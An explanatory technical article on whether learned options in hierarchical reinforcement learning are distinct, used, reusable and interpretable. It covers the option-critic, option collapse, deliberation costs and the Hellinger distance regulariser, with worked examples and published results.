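# Interpretability and modularity of learned options in hierarchical reinforcement learning

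## What options are, and what it means for them to be modular or interpretable

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent makes decisions at more than one level. A high-level policy picks a course of action that may take many steps, such as leaving a room, and a low-level policy carries it out one movement at a time. Researchers call these courses of action options, or skills. Engineers who write options by hand know what each one is for, but nobody knows this in advance about options that an agent learns from experience. It therefore takes experiments to find out whether people can understand learned options and reuse them one at a time. Most of the experiments that directly address this date from 2017 to 2024.

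In ordinary, single-level reinforcement learning, at each discrete time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy, π(a|s), is a table or neural network that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). With such a policy, the agent makes a new choice at every step. A robot crossing a building chooses joint forces thousands of times, and nothing in its policy marks the point where it stops heading for the stairs and starts going down them.

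### The option triple

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added longer courses of action to this picture with as little new machinery as they could. Their option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- the initiation set I, which lists the states where the option may start;
- the intra-option policy π, which gives the probability of each primitive action while the option runs;
- the termination function β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

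For an option that opens a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The termination function equals 1 once the door is open, and the initiation set contains only states with a door.

A policy over options, μ, picks one of the options whose initiation set includes the current state. That option's own policy then selects actions. After each step, the option stops with probability β(s), where s is the new state, and when it stops, μ picks again. This scheme is called call-and-return because it resembles a program that calls a subroutine and resumes when the subroutine finishes. A primitive action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so μ can use both primitive actions and longer options. Sutton and colleagues also proved that choosing among a fixed set of options in an MDP is a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem in which choices can take varying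 amounts of time. Standard learning algorithms therefore still work at this level, with options in place of actions.

Sutton and colleagues' running example is a grid of four rooms connected by four hallway cells. The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move goes the intended way with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. They wrote eight hallway options, two per room. Each option follows a shortest path to one of the room's two exits. Its initiation set is the room plus the other exit, and its termination function is 0 inside the room and 1 outside.

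They then compared planning with and without these options, using value iteration, a method that spreads the value of a goal outwards over repeated sweeps of the grid. With only primitive moves, which are single steps, the region of correctly valued cells grew by one cell per sweep. How much the hallway options helped depended on where the goal was. With a goal in a hallway, two sweeps covered all four rooms. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never reach it, so they had to add the primitive moves back in.

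Anyone can understand a hallway option, because three people decided beforehand where it may start, where it stops and what it is for. Sutton and colleagues stressed that their options were not black boxes but policies that can be "examined, changed, learned, and planned in their own right". That is true of the formalism, but it is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a person can examine every weight in a neural network without having any idea what the network will do next.

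### How agents store the options they learn

Learned options can be stored as a numbered list, in which each option has its own intra-option policy and termination function, but these are often less separate than they seem. In the Atari agents from *Disentangling Options with Hellinger Distance Regularizer* (Hyun, Choi and Kwak, 2019), the screen input passes through the same three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer for all four options, and only the outputs are separate.

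The other way is to train a single network that takes the state and a code z as inputs, and to treat each value of z as an option. The policy becomes π(a|s,z). Papers that do this mostly say "skill" instead of "option", and call z a latent variable because an observer sees the states the agent visits but not the code. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) defines a skill as a latent-conditioned policy that changes the state of the environment consistently.

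*Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Duan and Abbeel, 2017) trains one network to produce several skills, and a code with K possible values selects among them. During training, the agent draws a new value at the start of each episode (one attempt, from the starting state to the end) and keeps it until the episode ends. If the designer appends the code to the observation, changing the code changes only the bias term of the first hidden layer, and the skills share every other weight. If the designer instead takes the outer product of the code and the observation, each value of the code gets its own first-layer weights, and the skills share only the later layers. The shared network is attractive because it needs about as much experience as a single policy, whereas training K separate policies takes K times as much. Florensa, Duan and Abbeel never saw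 all the codes merge into one behaviour, but different codes sometimes gave very similar skills.

Repairing one skill can affect others because an update meant for z = 3 also changes layers that z = 5 depends on. Florensa and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the whole network after the first phase and training only a new high-level policy on top. Their method reuses the full set of skills but does not provide a way to change one of them separately.

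Learned options also tend to lose two parts of the triple, the initiation set and the termination condition. Florensa and colleagues run each skill for a fixed number of steps, as does *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024). Many methods let every option start in every state. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a long overview of the field, rightly treats these restrictions as sensible ways to shrink the search. But a latent skill of this kind, unlike a hallway option, doesn't specify where it works or when it is finished.

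### Entropy and mutual information

Much of the work on making skills differ relies on two quantities from information theory. *Information Theory* (Ghahramani, 2000) introduces the idea with the example of a dinner guest who has lost his friend's apartment number. The building has 4 floors of 8 apartments, so there are 32 possibilities. A neighbour mentions that the friend lives on the top floor, which leaves 8. The guest now needs three yes/no questions to find the apartment instead of five, so the neighbour has given him two bits of information.

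Entropy is the measure of uncertainty behind that count. For a code Z that takes value z with probability p(z),

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The conditional entropy H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once the state S is known. Mutual information is the difference:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

Scholarpedia's *Mutual information* gives the same reading as the apartment story, the expected drop in the number of yes/no questions.

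When training draws each of four skills equally often in the four-rooms grid, H(Z) is 2 bits. If each skill keeps the agent in a different room, the agent's position identifies the skill, so H(Z|S) is 0 and the mutual information I(S;Z) is 2 bits. If all four skills move the agent over the grid in the same way, its position gives no information about the skill, and the mutual information is 0. If two skills cover the left half indistinguishably and the other two do the same in the right half, the mutual information is 1 bit. Because the training procedure fixes how often it draws each skill, H(Z) is constant, and I(S;Z) can rise only if the skill becomes easier to guess from the state.

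A skill can be easy to guess from behaviour without being useful. Four skills that go to four neighbouring cells and stand there would also score close to 2 bits. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough to tell two skills apart, whether or not the difference means anything to a person. Klissarov and colleagues likewise note that inferring z from behaviour ensures only that the codes are separable.

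Entropy can also be used to count skills. Eysenbach and colleagues report exp(H(Z)), with entropy computed using natural logarithms, as the effective number of skills. If four skills are drawn equally often, the effective number is 4. If one is drawn 97 percent of the time and the other three 1 percent each, it is about 1.2.

### Why hierarchy was supposed to help

The hope that hierarchies could be divided into readable pieces comes from software. Klissarov and colleagues define modularity as the property that a solution to a subtask can be reused "without concern for exactly ...", and compositionality as the property that such solutions can be recombined to solve many more complex problems. They compare this to a programming library. A researcher can call a function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, without reading its code, and a maintainer can fix that code without rewriting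 the programs that use it. Their example of interpretability is a robot. A person can't follow a list of joint forces, but can check and correct a plan such as "reach the stairs" followed by "descend to the first floor".

They qualify the second hope, saying outright that not all hierarchical algorithms produce interpretable behaviour. Their summary table lists fifteen families of discovery methods and marks which help with exploration, transfer to new tasks and credit assignment (working out which decisions led to a reward), but it has no column for interpretability. In the lecture slides *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, who co-wrote the overview, puts "sometimes" in brackets before the claim that abstract representations are easier for humans to understand.

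Unlike a programmer, who names a function, specifies its inputs and outputs, and documents it so that other people can use it, an agent trained on task reward has no incentive to make its options understandable. When hierarchical agents are readable, it is usually because people have supplied the descriptions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes hierarchical policies as one way to make agents understandable, and several of the hierarchical systems it describes have low-level policies that come with human-language descriptions or carry out a planner's symbolic actions. Having several learned options also doesn't ensure that they specialise. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of neural networks built from parts, calls it "not trivial" to steer sub-policies towards distinct behaviours, and names separate supervision of the two levels as the simplest alternative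 to joint training. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) still cite overlap between options, and the use of only one of them, as reasons not to rely on autonomous discovery.

### Four questions to ask of any set of options

Claims that learned options are modular or interpretable run together several things that need separate evidence.

1. **Do the options differ?** One can compare their action probabilities in the same state, or measure the mutual information between the code and the states the agent reaches.
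2. **Are they all used?** The share of time each option runs answers this, or the effective number of skills. When options are copies of each other, or one does everything, or each lasts a single step, the usual name for the failure is option collapse.
3. **Can one be reused or changed alone?** The direct test is to replace or retrain one option and see whether the others, and the agent as a whole, still work. Carrying the entire frozen set to a new task is a weaker test.
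4. **Can a person say what it does and predict it?** People would have to describe an option and then forecast its behaviour in situations they have not seen. A caption under a video is poor evidence, since whoever wrote it had already watched the video.

Whether options differ from one another and whether the agent uses them all are separate questions. Suppose an agent in the four-rooms grid has learned four options, A to D, for getting from the top-left room to a goal in the bottom-right. A goes all the way to the goal, while B, C and D head for three other corners. The options differ by any measure, but the policy over options always picks A and never uses the other three. Something similar happens in practice. Hyun and colleagues added a training term that pushes options apart, but in the run whose usage they tabulated for the Atari game Seaquest, one option still ran 100 percent of the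 time.

Now suppose that training has gone better and the agent uses all four options. A takes the agent through the first hallway and stops, and B continues from there. B has only ever started from the cell where A stops, so if we replace A with a version that stops three cells further on, B walks into a wall. Each option handles a different part of the task and may have its own weights, but we can't replace A without retraining B. Testing B's initiation set would have exposed this dependence.

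The engineers retrain option B from every cell in the room, and it now works after any preceding option and in any task set in that building. Observers agree that B goes to the south doorway. When someone moves the doorway two cells to the left, they predict that B will go through the new gap, but it walks to the old position and pushes against the wall. B was reusable across tasks, but the observers' description was wrong because B had learned to go to a fixed location where the doorway happened to be.

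The order does not run backwards either. An option that always stands still is perfectly predictable.

### Three meanings of "disentangled"

The literature has a favourite word for success in this area, and its authors do not agree on what it means.

Hyun and colleagues call options disentangled when the options assign different probabilities to the actions in the same state. They measure this difference with the Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

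Hu and colleagues use a different meaning, in which each component of the skill code affects only one factor of the state. In their example, a learner driver controls a car's speed, direction and headlights. If changing the skill code alters all three at once, the skills are entangled, and the driver will struggle to switch on the lights while holding the car steady. To avoid this, they split the code into components and train each one to affect a single factor. One way to check the result is DCI, a set of three scores for how cleanly code components match known factors.

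Emunds and colleagues consider skills disentangled when each has an explicit goal and its own reward function. In Seaquest, their submarine has one skill each for fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing.

Skills can easily have one of these properties without the others. Two driving skills that each change speed, direction and headlights together, but in opposite ways, could count as disentangled under Hyun and colleagues' definition and entangled under Hu and colleagues'. Surfacing and rescuing have different rewards, but when a diver is directly above the submarine, both require moving up, so the Hellinger distance between the two skills could be close to 0 in that state. Emunds and colleagues limit their claim to why the agent selects a skill and what the skill is trained to achieve, and leave out how the network executes it. Plainer terms would be "distinct" for what Hyun and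 colleagues measure and "separately rewarded" for what Emunds and colleagues build. "Disentangled" could then be kept for codes in which each component changes one thing.

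## The option-critic: options learned from task reward alone

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) showed how to learn options given only a task reward and the number of options. Most earlier methods first searched for subgoals, states that looked worth reaching, and then trained a policy to reach each one. The option-critic instead trains the intra-option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options together on the same return, without subgoals or extra rewards. It also has no initiation sets, so every option can start in every state.

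The name comes from actor-critic methods, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the return that will follow. In the option-critic, the options and the policy over options make up the actor, and the critic estimates the value of each option.

### Option values and the two gradients

The option value Q(s,o) is the return to expect when option o is running in state s. It averages over the actions that the option might take:

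Q(s,o) = Σ π(a|s,o) Q(s,o,a).

Here Q(s,o,a) is the value of taking action a while o runs. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of arriving in the next state s′ with o still in charge:

Q(s,o,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) U(s′,o).

On arrival, the option either continues or stops, and U weights the two outcomes by their probabilities:

U(s′,o) = (1 − β(s′,o)) Q(s′,o) + β(s′,o) V(s′).

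V(s′) is the value of letting the policy over options choose again.

Both learning rules are gradients, which give the direction in which to change the parameters so that the return goes up. For the parameters θ of the intra-option policies, the gradient is a weighted sum, over the pairs of state and option that the agent visits, of

Σ ∂π(a|s,o)/∂θ · Q(s,o,a).

In the option-critic, an action becomes more likely within an option if it leads to more return on the whole task. Bacon and colleagues contrast this with subgoal methods, where each option maximises its own reward regardless of how this affects the whole task. The drawback of the option-critic is that its options have no goals of their own that an observer could discover.

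For the parameters ϑ of the termination functions, the terms of the sum are

−∂β(s′,o)/∂ϑ · A(s′,o), where A(s′,o) = Q(s′,o) − V(s′).

A is the advantage of the running option, which is how much better it is to continue that option than to choose again. A positive advantage lowers the probability of stopping and so lengthens the option, as *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains in restating the theorem, while a negative advantage raises that probability.

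### What the learned options looked like

Bacon and colleagues first tested the option-critic on the four-rooms grid. The agent started in a random cell, and the goal was in the east doorway. One move in three failed and sent the agent to a random adjacent empty cell. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. The option-critic learned this task about as quickly as two flat agents (agents without options), an ordinary actor-critic and SARSA, a standard method for learning action values. After 1,000 episodes, the researchers moved the goal to a random place in the lower-right room. Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic recovered faster than both flat agents.

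With both four and eight options, the agents were more likely to stop an option near a doorway. Sutton, Precup and Singh wrote their hallway options to end there, but nobody told these agents about doorways. This is the best evidence in the paper that reward alone can produce sensible boundaries between options.

A second test used Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball through a maze of polygons by changing its speed. Agents learned a near-optimal set of two, three or four options within 40 episodes. In many successful runs, the agent switched to the same option whenever the ball was near the goal.

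Agents with eight options learned four Atari games from screen images and beat the original DQN, a well-known flat agent, in three of them. The example of readable options comes from a different agent, which Bacon and colleagues trained on Seaquest with only two options. One option specialised in sequences that included the up button and the other in sequences that included the down button, and they show the submarine rising under one and then diving under the other. An observer who knows this can guess which way the submarine will move next, but not when it will turn round or why it is going there.

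### Why reward leaves options free to collapse

Let π* be the best flat policy for a task. An agent with options can earn exactly the same return as π* in several ways:

- Every option is a copy of π*. Then Q(s,o) = V(s) for every option, and it makes no difference which one runs or when it stops.
- One option is π*, and the policy over options always picks it. The other options can be anything at all.
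- Every option stops after one step. The policy over options then chooses again in every state and does all the work that π* would have done.

These are the three forms of option collapse. Collapsed options can still achieve the return of the optimal policy π* in an MDP, so distinct, readable options can at best match them. Training on return alone therefore doesn't favor the readable set. The third form can look like success. In four rooms, the options could be "up", "down", "left" and "right", which are distinct and perfectly predictable, but these are just the primitive actions, so no hierarchy remains.

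Of the three forms, the single-step form has the most documentation, and it follows from the termination gradient itself. Hyun, Choi and Kwak's Seaquest run is an example of the second form.

Suppose that option o is running when the agent arrives in s′. Carrying on with o is worth 0.98, and the best available option is worth 1.00. A greedy policy over options would pick the best one, so V(s′) = 1.00 and the advantage of o is −0.02. Putting these numbers into the formula for U gives

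U(s′,o) = 0.98(1 − β) + 1.00β = 0.98 + 0.02β.

This is largest at β = 1, so the gradient raises the probability of stopping. If o were the best option, its advantage would be 0 and the gradient would not change β. Under a greedy choice, no option has a positive advantage, so the update can raise β but never lower it. Value estimates fluctuate during training, so even the option that is best in the end will probably have ranked below another at times, and the resulting increases in its β are never reversed.

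In practice, the policy over options sometimes picks at random, which weakens this effect slightly. With two options with values 1.00 and 0.98 and a random pick one time in ten, V is 0.999. The better option then has an advantage of +0.001 and the worse one has −0.019, so the push towards stopping the worse option is still 19 times as strong as the push towards continuing the better one.

Bacon and colleagues observed that the termination gradient tends to shrink options over time, as one should expect if primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) concludes that options learned to maximize return "will tend to disappear".

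### Charging the agent for switching

In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) responded by changing what the agent optimises. They argued that a real agent has limited time to think and that choosing an option takes more computation than following one. They therefore subtract a deliberation cost, η, each time an option stops and the agent has to choose again. If γ is 0.99, this penalty is η per step for an option that always stops after one step, but only about 0.11η per step for one that continues with probability 0.9.

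In the termination gradient, the cost is simply added to the advantage, which becomes A + η. With η = 0.05, the option from the example goes from −0.02 to +0.03, and

U(s′,o) = 0.98 + 0.02β − 0.05β = 0.98 − 0.03β.

This is largest at β = 0, so the same option now keeps running. If another option were better by 0.20, the sum would be −0.15 and the running option would still stop. The cost is therefore how much better another option must be before switching is worthwhile. The 0.05 is only for illustration. Bacon and colleagues had already added a margin of 0.01 in their Atari agents, and Harb and colleagues tried costs between 0 and 0.03.

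Without a cost η, the average probability of stopping an option quickly rose to 100 percent in the Atari agents, so every option lasted one step. Higher costs lowered this probability by different amounts in different games, because the effect of η depends on its size relative to the values in the game.

The effect on readability is easiest to see in Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Harb and colleagues coloured the player's route by the running option. Without a deliberation cost, the colours changed constantly, but with one, a single option ran along a whole stretch of path and options stopped mostly at intersections, where the player must choose a direction. The boundaries between options in these pictures fall in sensible places, but the pictures come from one game, and nobody asked observers to predict what an option would do on a route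 they had not seen.

Moderate switching costs also raised scores. The table gives the final results for the simpler of two variants, which counts only the immediate cost of a switch.

| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

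Results were erratic in the other variant, which also counts future switching costs. The agent scored 8,700 on Asterix with a cost of 0.025, but 0 on Hero with a cost of 0.005. Harb and colleagues built their agent on A3C, a flat agent whose published scores are higher than any in the table for every game except Amidar. The comparison is rough, though, because A3C's evaluation started games differently.

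The deliberation cost addresses only one form of collapse and encourages another, in which the agent runs a single option for the whole episode. If that option is optimal, the agent earns the maximum return and incurs no switching cost. A readable set of options could match this solution without the deliberation cost, but with it, the set scores lower because it requires switching. Training may still settle on several options, as it did in Amidar, but nothing in the objective preserves them.

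### Does the task need more than one option?

Collapse into one option need not be a failure, because if one policy can solve the task, one option is the simplest adequate solution. The designer assumed that the task had parts. Klissarov and colleagues make the related point that hierarchical agents typically give up some performance to learn from less experience. That trade offers little benefit where a flat policy is easy to learn.

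Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, trained agents with one, two, four and eight options in four rooms, the option-critic's own test bed, using 350 random seeds for each. In a version where the agent loses one point per step, the expected number of steps to the goal fell from 962 with one option to 117 with eight. When they forced every option to stop after each step, the figures were 963 and 122, so nearly all of the gain remained.

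They traced the gain to a flaw in how the options learn. Bacon and colleagues had set the temperature, which controls how random an option's choice of action is, to 0.001. At that setting, a single lucky action can permanently determine an option's behaviour in a state. If four actions start equally likely, an estimated advantage of 0.008 raises the chosen action's probability above 0.7 in one update, and the option then rarely tries the others.

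In a version of the grid with random teleports, a typical option had become fixed on a wrong action in about 59 percent of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. But when the agent had eight, all of them were wrong in only 3.9 percent of states, so the extra options served as backups.

Liu and Jing then fixed the flaw by going back to the original reward and making 10 percent of actions random during the second half of training. With one option, the expected number of steps, measured without the random actions, fell from 307 to 55. With eight options, it rose slightly, from 56 to 60. Versions with neural networks and continuous movement also needed only one option once that option explored enough.

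The options in these agents differ from one another because each got stuck in different places. Each option heads the wrong way in more than half of the building.

This also casts doubt on the moved-goal experiment. The flat agents there used the same temperature of 0.001, so they may have done worse because they lacked the option-critic's spare options. This explanation is a guess, because Liu and Jing never moved the goal. Their test for stuck states needs a list of the correct actions in every state, which one can compute for a small grid but not for an Atari game.

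### Where hierarchy does help

Hierarchical agents have solved tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. To find out why, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested agents on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push a block out of the way or to a target. Their main hierarchical agent was HIRO, whose high-level policy sets a position for the low-level policy to reach, but they also tested an agent with options.

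First they tested whether hierarchy makes the task easier to learn. They trained a flat agent alongside HIRO and took 30 percent of the flat agent's training data from HIRO's experience. They also let the flat agent learn from the sum of rewards over several steps instead of one reward at a time. It did about as well as HIRO in three tasks and slightly worse in the fourth. Evidently it could learn these tasks using joint forces alone once it had good experience, but it had lacked a way to find that experience.

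The next experiment removed the high-level policy. It trained five flat policies on the task reward and picked one at random every few steps to control the robot. This matched HIRO in three of the four tasks. Picking a new policy at every step was almost always worse.

Nachum and colleagues conclude that hierarchy helped mainly through exploration. Sticking to one behaviour for a while moves the robot further than constant switching does. The five policies had no assigned roles and no policy over options to coordinate them, so this benefit doesn't depend on meaningful options and isn't evidence that the agent has found the natural parts of a task. But Nachum and colleagues trained on one task at a time, used options of fixed length and did not measure transfer. Options with separate purposes could still help an agent that has to reuse them across many tasks.

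### The cost of committing to an option

Committing to an option helps an agent explore, but it can reduce return once the agent has learned the task. If a slip moves the agent to an unexpected state, a different option may now be better, but the agent can't switch until the current one ends. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) divides this loss into two parts. One arises when the agent acts, because it continues with an option that is no longer the best. The other arises in training, because the policy over options learns choices that are good only if the agent must stick to them.

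The worked example is a small grid in which each step subtracts one point from the score. An agent that follows each option until it terminates, both in training and when acting, scores −12. If the same agent can choose an option at every step when acting, it scores −11. If it is also trained for choosing at every step, it scores −8.

The option-critic shows the same pattern in four rooms. With eight options and a slip probability of one third, agents took 28.9 steps on average when each option ran until it terminated. The same agents took 23.4 steps when they could choose again after every step. Agents averaged 16.8 steps with a training method that follows options to their end while gathering experience but learns values for choosing at every step. Choosing again at every step reduced the average in all twelve settings that Liu and Jing tried, although results varied widely between runs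 in several of them.

Agents that chose an option again at every step from the start of training did worse, which fits the idea that commitment helps exploration. For agents with eight options, this result is hard to reconcile with *When Do Options Help?*, by the same two researchers. In that paper, on the original reward, learned termination helped agents with two options and made little difference with four, but agents with eight did better when they had to choose at every step. Both papers use the option-critic in four rooms, so the benefit of early commitment may depend on finer details of the set-up.

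In this grid, the agent takes 28.9 steps when it commits to its options and 23.4 when it may switch after every move. The difference roughly measures how much speed is lost by making the agent's behavior more readable. An observer who knows which option is running has some idea of the next several moves if the agent commits to it, but only of the next move if the agent may switch.

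## The Hellinger distance regulariser: options pushed towards different actions

A deliberation cost makes options last longer, but it gives the agent no reason to make them different. In 2019, Hyun and colleagues ran the most direct test of what happens when training forces options to differ. They added a training term to the option-critic that rewards differences between the options' action probabilities, then checked how far apart the options ended up, which ones the agent used, and whether anyone could tell what they were for.

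The Hellinger distance regulariser is based on the assumption that options with different action probabilities will take on different roles. The results mostly concern this assumption and don't support it very well.

### Measuring how far apart two options are

Suppose that in some state there are three actions. Option P chooses them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and option Q with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The Hellinger distance between the two options in that state is

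H(P,Q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)).

The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. Here it is √0.07 + 0.2 + √0.07, or about 0.73, so the distance is √0.27, or about 0.52 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

For m options, the regulariser is the average distance over all pairs:

L = 2/(m(m − 1)) · Σ H(πᵢ, πⱼ), summed over pairs i < j.

The regulariser averages the Hellinger distance over the six possible pairs of the four options. The training objective rewards a higher average with a weight of 0.007, alongside the task reward and a deliberation cost of 0.01. The agents also receive the usual small bonus for random behaviour, which works against the regulariser because options that choose actions uniformly at random are all the same.

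The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), is a more familiar measure of difference than the Hellinger distance. The KL divergence and the squared Hellinger distance are both f-divergences, which have the form Σ qᵢ f(pᵢ/qᵢ) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = 1 − √t gives the squared Hellinger distance.

Hyun and colleagues rejected KL divergence as a regulariser because it has no upper limit. Suppose two options choose among three actions with probabilities P = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and Q = (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). Their KL divergence is 4.4 and their Hellinger distance is 0.89. If the small probabilities fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, the KL divergence more than doubles to 9.2, while the Hellinger distance rises to 0.99. The options behave almost exactly as before, but an agent trained to maximise KL divergence would make rare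 actions ever rarer.

They also considered the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. It has no closed formula for continuous distributions, and they needed one because a simulated robot's options output a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) over joint forces. The Hellinger distance does have a formula in that case. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and with means d apart, it is

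H = √(1 − exp(−d²/8σ²)).

An awkward consequence of this formula for robots is that the distance between two options can grow just because both become more precise. Suppose one option pushes a joint with an average force of 0.50 and another with 0.60. If σ is 0.1, the distance between them is 0.34. If σ falls to 0.02, the distance nearly triples to 0.98, even though the average forces haven't changed.

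### What the regularised agents learned

Hyun and colleagues gave each agent four options and ran each method five times on six Atari games and on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. The table gives the averages for the plain option-critic and the regularised version.

| Task | Reward, plain | Reward, regularised | Distance, plain | Distance, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
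| Amidar | 319 | 306 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Asterix | 4,322 | 3,986 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Breakout | 350 | 355 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Hero | 14,714 | 15,230 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,935 | 1,911 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Seaquest | 1,688 | 1,724 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Hopper | 1,393 | 1,378 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Walker2d | 1,805 | 1,664 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,404 | 1,773 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Swimmer | 35.0 | 36.1 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

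The regulariser increased the distance in all ten tasks, as it was designed to, with little loss of reward. Reward went up in five tasks and down in five, and the change was larger than the plain agent's standard deviation only in HalfCheetah.

In the MuJoCo tasks, the plain agents' options were already far apart, probably in part because the distance grows with the number of joints. If two options' average forces differ by 2σ on one joint, the distance is 0.63. If they differ that much on six independent joints, it is 0.97. The plain agents' distances rose with the number of joints they controlled, from 0.59 in Swimmer, which has two, to 0.79 in Hopper, which has three, and 0.84 and 0.92 in HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have six.

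The KL divergence between options rose in every Atari game but one. The paper's text names Hero as the exception, but its table shows Ms. Pac-Man, where the divergence fell from 10.6 to 7.4. Hyun and colleagues kept every action's probability at or above 0.0001 so that options would not become fully deterministic. Assuming natural logarithms, this limits the KL divergence to 9.2, so the regularised agents could not have matched 10.6.

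The strongest evidence for the regulariser comes from the game Hero. Without it, the agent's two main options had nearly the same action probabilities in sample frames from the game. With it, options differed in most of the sample frames. The plain agent had seemed to have specialised, because in the run with tabulated usage it spent 67 percent of its time in one option and 30 percent in the other. The two options also occupied different regions of a t-SNE map of the network's internal states, which places similar states close together. Someone who looked only at the map would have missed how similar the options' action probabilities were, so the distance is worth measuring even if one doesn't train on it.

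### Distances between options that never act

The average covers all six pairs of options, including pairs with options that the agent never uses. In Seaquest, where the distance rose most, the tabulated runs used one option 100 percent of the time, both with and without the regulariser. Three of the six pairs therefore contained one unused option, and the other three contained two. In HalfCheetah, the distance was 1.00 even though only one option ever ran.

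If an option never runs, changing its action probabilities cannot lower the reward, so the regulariser can push it away from the other options and towards any actions.

The regulariser had no consistent effect on how many options the agents used. The effective number of options can be calculated from the published usage rates as exp(H), where H is their entropy. With the regulariser, it rose from 1.0 to 2.0 in Asterix and from 1.0 to 2.8 in Hopper, but fell from 2.0 to 1.8 in Hero and from 2.9 to 2.4 in Ms. Pac-Man. The usage rates come from a single run per task, whereas the distances are averages, so the direction of change in any one task could easily be chance.

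HalfCheetah also had the largest gain in reward. Hyun and colleagues noticed that the regularised agent settled on a single option after about 200,000 steps, while the plain agent took about 800,000, and they suspect that settling earlier raised the reward. If so, the regulariser helped most where it led the agent to abandon the other options sooner. However, the gain may not be real, because the regularised runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 551.

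A distance close to 1 is also a problem in the Atari games because it means that the four options favour four different actions in a typical state. If only one of those actions is good, three of the options are wrong there. The regulariser penalises options for agreeing even where they should, such as when a diver is overhead and the options for surfacing and rescuing should both move up. It can therefore make an option worse in the states where a later task might need it.

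### Did the options pursue different rewards?

Hyun and colleagues hoped that people could use distinct options to steer an agent, as a football coach switches between attacking and defensive tactics. They looked for signs of this in Swimmer, where one part of the reward grows with forward movement and the other penalises large forces. For each option, they drew histograms of both parts, recorded while that option was running.

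In the plain agent, the histograms largely overlapped. In the regularised agent, the two main options had similar force penalties but differed in forward movement. The researchers concluded that option 2 had specialised in moving forward.

It is unclear which option is the forward-moving one, because the text doesn't match the usage table for this experiment. The text lists options 0 and 2 as the regularised agent's main ones, but in the table options 1 and 3 ran 60 and 25 percent of the time, and option 2 only 9 percent. For the plain agent, the main options are 1 and 2 in the text but 2 and 3 in the table. The labels in the text are always one lower, so this is probably a numbering mistake, and the forward-moving option is probably the one that ran 25 percent of the time. The general table of usage rates differs again for Swimmer, with one option running 85 percent of the time, presumably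 because it describes a different run.

Even with the numbering corrected, a histogram can't show that the option causes the forward movement, because the policy over options might pick it at the fast point of each stroke. Forcing the agent to use one option for a whole episode and measuring its speed would test this, but Hyun and colleagues did not report such a test. They wrote that they had separated the options statistically but had not managed to interpret what the options meant.

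### Swapping labels leaves the distance unchanged

More training would not have solved this, because the regulariser does not measure whether an option does the same kind of thing in different states.

In a corridor of ten cells, numbered from left to right, option X might go left with probability 0.9 and option Y right with probability 0.9. Their Hellinger distance is then 0.63 in every cell. If the two options swap behaviour in cells 3, 4 and 8, so that X goes right there and Y goes left, the distance in those cells is still 0.63 because H(Y,X) = H(X,Y). The average distance over the corridor therefore stays the same.

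An observer who watched the original X for a few steps could predict the rest. The new X usually goes left from cell 5 and right from cell 4, so it moves back and forth between them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to divide the two behaviours between the options across ten cells. All of them get the same score, but only two give one option that always heads left and another that always heads right.

With four options, their labels can be reordered in any state without changing the average of the six pairwise distances there. The reward also stays the same if the options terminate where needed and the policy over options follows the new labels, because the agent still takes the same actions with the same probabilities. Any measure that compares options one state at a time has this problem, including a symmetric sum of KL divergences.

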